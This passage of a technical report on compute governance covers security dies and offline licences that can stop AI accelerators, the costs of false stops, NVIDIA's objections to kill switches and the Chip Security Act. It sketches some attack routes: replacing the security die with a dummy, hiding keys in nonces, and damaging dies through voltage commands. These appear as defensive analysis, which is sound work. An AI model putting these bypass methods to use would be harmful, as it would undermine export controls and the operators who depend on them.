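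A third body of work uses protection profiles, which are formal lists of security requirements for a type of product under Common Criteria, an international certification scheme. ICCC's *A Protection Profile for Chiplet Systems* (2026), the abstract of a talk given in September, describes a draft profile for packages with several dies. The draft covers corrupted parts from the supply chain and physical attacks between dies. Its requirements come from five tasks: setting up the dies' keys and identities, transferring ownership, debugging, secure boot, and remote attestation.

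*Securing Chiplet-Based AI Designs* (Gaignoux, 2025), a set of slides from a security company that helped develop the profile, gives a more specific list. Every chiplet must have a trusted identity, prove it cryptographically, report its own state and be able to recover from an attack. At start-up, a primary chiplet authenticates the others and combines their reports. For the security die itself, there is an established profile for tamper-resistant security chips. Eurosmart's *BSI-CC-PP-0084-V2-2026 and BSI-CC-PP-0125-2026* (2026) reports that this profile was updated in 2026.

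Most of these requirements make the compute die prove something to the rest of the package, and a security die could use that proof to decide whether to cut the power. None of them requires the compute die to receive proof in return and stop running without it. Adding that may take little engineering work, because Gaignoux's list of minimum functions includes mutual authentication, and a die that can already check another die's identity has most of the circuits it needs to check a licence.

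Security companies expect every die to contain some of these circuits. *Securing Chiplet-Based Platforms*, a Semiconductor Engineering article by the security vendor Rambus, recommends one main security chiplet that makes the decisions and a smaller root of trust in each of the other chiplets. Rambus sells both. *Securing the New Frontier* (Sadr and Lin, 2024) describes an alternative that requires less of the inner dies. The dies at the package's edge act as a firewall, and a security management die has to establish trust before the inner dies may communicate. This would restrict what a compute die can exchange with the outside, but a job already in its memory could continue.

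The circuits can be small. *Lightweight Authenticated Integration and In-Field Secure Operation* describes a design that combines a small security core with a hardware firewall for packages of chiplets from different suppliers. In the custom-chip version, the core and firewall added 0.49 percent to the area and 1.2 percent to the power.

### What a separate chiplet costs

A designer who has to cooperate anyway might prefer to put the security functions on the compute die and avoid the extra die. *Security Helper Chiplets* (Aghanoury, Ghosh and Sehatbakhsh, 2025) compares the cost of the two approaches by modelling three arrangements: a single chip with built-in security, several chiplets that each have their own security, and several chiplets that share a separate security chiplet. In the shared arrangement, one security chiplet serves three ordinary chiplets and is made with an old 65-nanometre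 process, while the other arrangements use an expensive 7-nanometre process for their security circuits.

The separate chiplet saves money mainly through reuse. The model multiplies the cost of designing one chip by

k × u + r × (1 − u)

where k is the number of product variants, u is the share of the design work that the variants cannot have in common, and r measures how much of the rest the designer has to redo. With the study's values of u = 0.1 and r = 1, designing seven variants costs 1.6 times as much as designing one. Seven separate chips, each needing a full design, would cost seven times as much. After the extra costs of packaging, the chiplet approach becomes cheaper overall once there are more than six variants.

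That threshold doesn't apply directly to AI accelerators. The modelled products start at 20 square millimetres and grow by 10 with each variant, whereas a large compute die is around 800. An accelerator maker also sells few variants of each generation. A security die shared by several makers could pass the threshold more easily, but sharing it would require a common interface such as UCIe's. None of the figures comes from a manufactured product.

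The model also shows why a gate should have few wires. It divides the cost of each chiplet by the chance that one connection works, raised to the power of the number of connections. If one connection in a million fails, a security die with 20 connections would fail in about 0.002 percent of packages, and a memory relay with 4,096 would fail in about 0.4 percent. The formula counts only the cost of the chiplet with the bad connection, but in an accelerator that connection could also ruin the neighboring compute dies and HBM.

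Aghanoury and colleagues also simulated how much a processor slows down when it has to wait for security checks, adding a delay of two or eight clock cycles to either a common type of instruction or a rarer one. They conclude that frequent checks should stay on the processor's die, while rare ones suit a separate chiplet. A licence check every few seconds is far rarer than anything they tested, so running it from a separate die would barely slow the compute die.

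### Which control points can work together

Without the designer's help, an integrator can combine a switch on the power input with control of the HBM's reset. The reset control is in a different place from the power switch, so it gives an attacker a second mechanism to bypass, but both can only stop the accelerator.

Disclosure lets the security die combine guarding the flash memory with control of power or reset. This combination is more useful because each forced restart lets the security die choose the firmware again. For example, it could require a firmware version in which the maker has fixed a flaw, and restart the accelerator if it has run the old version for too long.

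Passive changes also let the security die slow the compute die. A capped PLL multiplier sets the top speed, and a lower voltage keeps the logic from running much faster even if someone defeats the cap. A clock gate adds short pauses that leave the data intact.

Heartbeat enforcement complements a power switch because the two have different weaknesses. An owner who bypasses the switch still lacks a valid heartbeat. The switch can keep the power off even if the compute die's designer has hidden a way past the heartbeat.

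Adding more gates helps much less if the same part operates all of them. Suppose the security die controls the power switch, the reference clock, the compute die's reset and the HBM's reset, all through plain signals. The compute die needs all four, but an attacker who can remove the security die can open all four gates at once by putting a dummy in its place. The dummy needs no secrets, because it only has to hold three wires at fixed voltages and pass on the signal from an ordinary oscillator.

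Extra gates add real protection only if each one gives the attacker a separate hard task. If the compute die requires a heartbeat, the dummy fails however well it imitates the other signals. If the base dies and the regulators also check signatures, the attacker has to get past those checks too. The keys also need to be independent, because if all three parts accept commands signed with the same key, an attacker who obtains that key can command all of them.

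## What happens when permission runs out, or the security die fails or is misused?

A licence can lapse because an owner broke the rules, or because an honest owner's network connection failed. The security die cannot distinguish these cases, since in both it receives no valid permission, and it stops the compute die. A licensing scheme therefore has to limit the harm to honest owners when something goes wrong, and it must not give anyone an easy way to shut down other people's accelerators.

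### How an offline licence works

Petrie's *Embedded Off-Switches* describes a licensing procedure that works even if the accelerator has no network connection. His design puts the procedure in circuits on the compute die, but a security die could follow the same steps.

1. When the power comes on, a counter called the usage allowance starts at zero, and the logic that the circuit controls cannot run.
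2. The circuit generates a nonce, a random number that it will use only once, and sends it out of the accelerator.
3. The owner passes the nonce to the licensing authority, which could be a national regulator or a group of countries under a treaty.
4. If the authority approves, it signs the nonce with its private key. The signed reply is the licence.
5. The circuit checks the signature against the nonce and, if it is valid, adds a fixed amount to the allowance.
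6. Each operation subtracts one from the allowance. At zero, the circuit stops the logic.

The nonce prevents an owner from using a licence twice. Petrie proposes 128-bit nonces and estimates the chance of a new one matching an earlier one at about 10⁻²⁵, even after 36 trillion licences. That total corresponds to a million accelerators with 10,000 circuits each, and two licences per circuit a day for five years. Petrie's printed calculation uses 1,000 circuits, which would give a tenth as many licences, but the chance is negligible either way.

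Checking a signature takes only the authority's public key, so the accelerator holds no secret for an attacker to extract. The key is part of the circuit's permanent wiring, which keeps an attacker from replacing it.

A security die cannot detect individual operations, so it would count hours or energy instead. It would need one 16-byte nonce per licence, short enough for a technician to read out over the phone.

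If a security die starts with no allowance each time it powers on, a power loss at a data centre leaves every accelerator there unable to work until it receives a new licence. The die could keep its allowance in non-volatile memory, but it would then need protection against an attacker who restores an old copy of that memory.

### Why the accelerator stops by default

The alternative is an accelerator that runs until the authority sends an "off" signal. Honest owners would prefer this, because a broken connection would never interrupt their work. But Petrie points out that nobody can reliably deliver the signal to an accelerator that is offline, physically shielded and in an unknown place. A smuggler would only have to block it. If the accelerator stops by default, a smuggler who blocks messages also blocks the next licence, which the accelerator needs to keep running. Petrie calls the stop-by-default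 design a deadman's switch, like the handle that a train driver has to keep holding down.

The authority cannot take back a licence after issuing it. A thief who takes an accelerator with 14 days of permission left can use all 14 days, or spread them over a longer period if the allowance counts work rather than time. A shorter licence reduces this loss but gives honest owners less time to fix a broken connection. Petrie suggests licences that last for days, with satellite links or hand-carried storage devices as emergency routes. If an owner renews a 14-day licence whenever seven days remain, an outage has to last at least a week to stop the accelerator.

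### Thousands of switches instead of one die

Petrie's design spreads thousands of "security blocks" across the compute die instead of using a separate security die. Each block generates its own nonces, checks its own licences and keeps its own allowance. Each also performs a small task the compute die needs, such as addition, or sending data left or right according to the first bit of its address. When a block's allowance runs out, it stops performing that task.

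The blocks can be small. A compact circuit for checking signatures takes about 9,000 logic gates, or 36,000 transistors at four per gate. Petrie puts the total for each block, including its other circuitry, below 40,000 transistors. Ten thousand blocks would need at most 400 million transistors, or 0.5 percent of the 80 billion in an H100.

An attacker has only one part to defeat in a design with a single security die, but in a design with many blocks has to disable most of them without damaging the logic around them. Doing this with a focused ion beam, which cuts and rewires finished circuits, would take thousands of precise edits, and most such tools cannot work as finely as the newest manufacturing processes. A voltage disturbance would have to defeat thousands of separate checks, which the blocks can make at random times. Petrie mainly wants to stop a secret project with a budget of about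 a billion dollars from unlocking 10,000 accelerators or more.

The blocks can work in different ways, so a flaw in one type would not unlock the whole die. One variant replaces the random number with the block's identity and a count of the licences it has used. Another uses no cryptography. It shares 10,000 secret bits with the authority, and each licence must contain the 50 bits that the nonce selects. After 100 licences, an attacker who had recorded them all would know up to half of the bits and need about 2²⁵ guesses to forge the next licence, which would take about a year at one guess per second.

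This approach requires much more help from the compute die's designer, who has to place the blocks throughout the layout and make sure that no useful path bypasses them. Petrie acknowledges that this could complicate the physical design and that a flaw in the blocks could prevent legitimate use. The blocks would also be harder to audit than a small, separate security die. Petrie proposes that auditors review the final design and take apart a sample of the manufactured chips.

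Both designs rely on a signing key held outside the accelerator. If every block accepts the same key, someone who steals it can unlock all of them. Petrie suggests dividing control of the key among several parties and using different keys for different batches of chips.

### What a lapse does at each control point

The effect on the owner depends on which control point the security die uses when the allowance reaches zero.

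| Control point | Immediate effect | What survives | How work resumes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Power | The compute die stops within microseconds | Possibly the HBM's contents | Full restart |
| Clock gate | The compute die pauses | Everything, if the HBM keeps refreshing | The gate opens |
| Firmware source | None until the next restart, which then fails | The running job | Start-up with a new licence |
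| HBM reset | The job crashes | Nothing in the HBM | The owner reloads the job from storage |
| Gate in the HBM base die | The job crashes unless the firmware had a warning | The HBM's contents | The gate opens, and the owner restarts the job if it crashed |
| HBM encryption key | The HBM's contents become unreadable | Nothing, if the security die erases the key | New key, then a reload from storage |

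Controlling the firmware source lets the security die enforce an expiry date only if it can also force a restart. Erasing the encryption key is too drastic a response to a late renewal because it would destroy an honest owner's work.

A clock pause does the least harm, and the paused accelerator keeps its data. The benefit is limited in a large job, though, because the other accelerators soon need its results. Communication software usually reports a failure after waiting for a set time, so a longer pause ends the job anyway.

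### Ending a licence in stages

The security die can determine days in advance when a licence will run out, so it need not stop the compute die without warning. With a 14-day licence, it could alert the operator when seven days remain and repeat the alert every day.

If nobody has renewed the licence when one day remains, the security die slows the compute die to half speed. An operator who missed the alerts would probably notice the slowdown, since one slow accelerator slows the whole synchronised job. If the allowance counts work rather than time, running at half speed also makes the last day's allowance last two days.

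Shortly before the allowance reaches zero, the security die signals the firmware to save the job. Saving a large job takes longer than the three seconds calculated earlier for one accelerator, because many accelerators share the same storage. Sixteen thousand Rubin accelerators hold up to 4.6 petabytes in their HBM. Saving all of it at a combined 10 terabytes per second would take nearly eight minutes, so it would be sensible to send the signal ten minutes before the allowance runs out.

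The security die then pauses the clock and lets the HBM keep refreshing. If a licence arrives within the next few hours, the compute die can continue from the same step, though a large job may have to restart from its saved copy. If none arrives, the security die cuts the power. It keeps to this schedule even if the compute die's firmware ignores every signal, so an owner cannot postpone the stop by changing the firmware.

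### How much false stops cost

A security die will sometimes stop a compute die that has permission. A stray particle could change a bit in the allowance, a dip in the supply voltage could reset the security die, or its firmware could contain a bug. No measured rate exists, but suppose each accelerator suffers one false stop per 50 years of operation. A fleet of 100,000 would then have

100,000 / 50 = 2,000 false stops a year

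or about 5.5 a day.

Large clusters already fail more often than that. Meta's Llama 3 run had 466 interruptions in 54 days on 16,000 accelerators, or about one per five accelerator-years. At that rate, 100,000 accelerators would have about 54 interruptions a day, and the false stops would add roughly 10 percent. The comparison is approximate because Meta's figure covers interruptions of every kind on one cluster of H100s, and newer hardware may behave differently.

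One stopped accelerator halts the whole training job, because each accelerator processes part of the data and all of them must combine their results before the next step can begin. The operator has to replace the stopped accelerator, reload the last saved copy of the job and repeat the work done since then. If that takes 15 minutes, the losses from false stops are as follows.

| Accelerators in the job | False stops per day | Training time lost |
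|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 0.05 | 0.06% |
| 16,000 | 0.9 | 0.9% |
| 100,000 | 5.5 | 5.7% |

For the largest job, this wastes about 137,000 accelerator-hours a day. If each stop affected only its own accelerator, the loss would be 1.4 accelerator-hours a day. Petrie and Aarne guess that buyers would ordinarily accept an overhead of 1 to 2 percent. Keeping the loss to 1 percent in a job of 100,000 accelerators would require no more than one false stop per 285 accelerator-years.

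The security die could also reduce the time lost to its mistakes. If it reacted to an internal error by pausing the clock for ten seconds while it tested itself, and the job waited, 5.5 errors a day would stop work for less than a minute, or about 0.06 percent of the day.

Permanent failures are worse, because nobody can easily replace a die inside a finished package. The compute die must not run without a working security die, so if the security die fails, the owner loses the whole accelerator. The voting scheme that Petrie and Aarne suggest, with processors from three manufacturers, would reduce this risk. If each die had a 2 percent chance of failing in a year and the failures were independent, the chance of losing at least two of the three that year would be about 0.12 percent.

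The weak assumption is that false stops occur independently. A bug in the security dies' firmware or an outage at the licensing authority could stop all 100,000 accelerators at once, causing as many false stops as the assumed rate would produce in 50 years. Installing new firmware on a small part of the fleet first would limit the effect of a bug, and long licences would limit the effect of an outage.

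### NVIDIA's case against kill switches

Someone could also cause these failures deliberately. In August 2025, NVIDIA argued in *No Backdoors. No Kill Switches. No Spyware* that a built-in control for disabling its processors would be a single point of failure and a gift to hackers. It compared the idea to a car dealer keeping a remote control for the customer's parking brake.

NVIDIA cites the Clipper Chip as a historical example. This 1993 encryption chip, backed by the US National Security Agency, would have given the government access to the keys. Researchers found serious flaws in the system, and according to NVIDIA, government access by itself undermined users' confidence. The company rejects comparisons with remotely erasing a phone, because the phone's owner chooses and controls that feature.

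NVIDIA had a commercial reason to respond publicly. The Cyberspace Administration of China had accused it of building kill switches and extensive tracking into the H20, a version of the H100 for the Chinese market, according to heise online's *Nvidia's response to China*. Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia defiant over backdoors and kill switches in GPUs* reports that Chinese regulators summoned NVIDIA executives for questioning about this. NVIDIA published its denial in English and Chinese. The episode suggests that foreign buyers would be very reluctant to accept an openly declared security die under American control, since even the suspicion of a hidden kill switch caused a dispute.

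### What the Chip Security Act would require

Chinese suspicion grew while American lawmakers were considering the Chip Security Act, introduced in May 2025 to stop smuggling of AI chips. The Act is mainly about where chips are. The original bill would also have directed the Commerce Department to study mechanisms that check a chip's workload or change how it functions, including by slowing it or disabling it with a kill switch, according to the Center for Cybersecurity Policy and Law's *Congress' Proposed Chip Security Act Threatens to Create New Cyber Vulnerabilities*.

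The House Foreign Affairs Committee approved a version of the Chip Security Act on 26 March 2026 (*Chairman Mast, HFAC, Advances Chip Security Act*, 2026). The Congressional Budget Office's cost estimate for that version, *H.R. 3447, Chip Security Act* (2026), lists on-site audits, legal attestations and location trackers as possible mechanisms but does not mention an off switch. In its *Action Alert* (2026), FDD Action, an advocacy group that supports the bill, describes the required measures as a way to detect and prevent smuggling.

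Under text filed with the House Rules Committee (2026) in June, a chip would keep running even if a mechanism failed to confirm that nobody had illegally diverted it. The Commerce Department could require a report of any such failure, including when there are signs of tampering.

The Act is close to passing but is not yet law. Tim Scott, who chairs the Senate Banking Committee, agreed on 3 December 2026 to attach it to the annual defence bill. According to *US Congress Moves to Ban Blackwell Chip Sales to China* (Faisal, 2026), his was the last approval the Act's supporters needed for this step.

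NVIDIA has moved towards location checks. Bill Foster, one of the Act's sponsors, says that the company's representatives privately told him the Act's tracking measures were feasible, according to Newsroom America's *Nvidia Privately Told Lawmaker Chip Tracking Is Feasible, Despite Industry Group's Doubts* (2026). The Semiconductor Industry Association, to which NVIDIA belongs, had called them "potentially infeasible". On 30 November 2026, NVIDIA announced that cloud providers outside the United States that rent out its processors must use Fleet Intelligence, which verifies the processors' identity and location. The tool already covers more than 100,000 processors and had been largely optional, according to TechPowerUp's *NVIDIA Makes GPU Location Checks Mandatory for Non-US AI Cloud Providers*. It helps auditors find diverted hardware, which is a much smaller step than giving someone the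 power to stop that hardware from working.

### How someone could misuse a security die

NVIDIA's warning about hackers applies less to offline licences than to a remote "off" command. Someone who steals the authority's signing key can issue licences, which defeats the scheme but doesn't stop anyone's accelerators. To stop accelerators, an attacker has to destroy every copy of the key or block renewals until the allowances run out. Petrie proposes keeping encrypted backups of the key in several countries or regions to guard against its loss.

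The authority itself is a greater danger, because it can stop a rival's accelerators by refusing to renew their licences. Owners who renew with seven days left would have a week's notice, which is enough time to save their work but not to replace their hardware.

Firmware updates could allow a much faster attack. Anyone who can sign new firmware for the security dies can instruct every die to close its gate immediately. The designer could put the licence check and the gate in fixed circuits that no update can change, but then nobody could repair a flaw in them.

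The nonces could also leak secrets. A true random number looks the same as encrypted data, so a malicious security die could hide a 32-byte encryption key in two 16-byte nonces. Petrie notes that exporting nonces may worry operators of isolated data centres. The thousands of blocks in his design increase the risk, since even 1,000 would send out 16 kilobytes per round of licences. The variant with a licence counter mostly avoids this problem, because an owner can predict each nonce and check that it contains nothing else.

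### Damage from the wrong voltage

A security die that can choose the compute die's voltage could permanently damage the compute die. Dynamic power rises with the square of the voltage, so raising the supply from 0.7 to 0.9 volts at the same clock speed increases dynamic power by 65 percent. A 1,400-watt compute die would then produce about 2,300 watts of heat if all its power were dynamic. A cooling system built for 1,400 watts might not remove that much heat, and too high a voltage can also break down the transistors' thin insulation.

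Smaller voltage changes would be harder to notice. A slightly high voltage makes transistors age faster, and the early failures would look like ordinary wear. A slightly low voltage can cause occasional arithmetic errors without crashing the compute die. A saboteur might find it more useful to corrupt a rival's training run this way than to stop it.

The simplest protection is to give the security die an input switch that can only turn the power on or off. If the security die has to send voltage commands, the package should contain a separate circuit that cuts the supply when the voltage exceeds a fixed limit. Resistors or fuses can set that limit so that no firmware can raise it. A fixed lower limit works less well because the lowest safe voltage depends on the clock speed.

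An attacker who controls an on/off switch could still wear out the package's solder joints by switching the power repeatedly, because each cycle cools and reheats the package, which strains the joints. A circuit that enforces a minimum time between power cuts would prevent this.

### Who should be able to stop an accelerator?

One of governance researchers' two main answers to the fear of misuse is an open design, which Petrie, Aarne and their colleagues propose for the guarantee processor. If the security die's design were public too, buyers could look for a hidden "off" command. Openness addresses technical flaws like the Clipper Chip's, but not users' distrust of whoever holds the keys.

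The other answer is to require approval from several parties, as Petrie suggests for the signing keys. Suppose n parties each hold a key and a licence needs k signatures. Any k of them can permit work that the rest oppose, and any n − k + 1 can stop the accelerators by refusing to sign. For five parties, the choices look like this.

| Signatures required | Parties needed to issue a licence | Parties needed to block one |
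|---|---|---|
| 1 of 5 | 1 | 5 |
| 2 of 5 | 2 | 4 |
| 3 of 5 | 3 | 3 |
| 4 of 5 | 4 | 2 |
| 5 of 5 | 5 | 1 |

The two numbers add up to n + 1, so a rule that makes improper licences harder to issue also makes sabotage easier. Two rival states cannot solve this by themselves. If one signature is enough, each can license its own accelerators without limit. If both must sign, each can shut down the other's accelerators. Adding a third party that both accept would allow a two-of-three rule, which would stop either rival from doing these things alone. But as Petrie, Aarne and their colleagues observe, the major powers have no neutral inspector whom they all trust, and a neutral key holder may be just as hard to find.

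In a slowdown-only mode, the security die would respond to an expired licence by limiting the compute die to, say, 10 percent of its normal speed, but would never stop it. Fixed circuits would guarantee this minimum, so even a hostile authority could not completely turn off a hospital's or a rival's systems. The owner of 100,000 unlicensed accelerators would have the computing power of 10,000, and a 100-day training run would take nearly three years.

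Ten percent may still be enough for someone who has stolen a model and wants to run it for a few users. A designer could therefore reserve a full shutdown for break-ins that sensors in the package detect. The security die would trigger the shutdown without any message from outside, but a false alarm from a sensor would also shut down an honest owner's accelerator.
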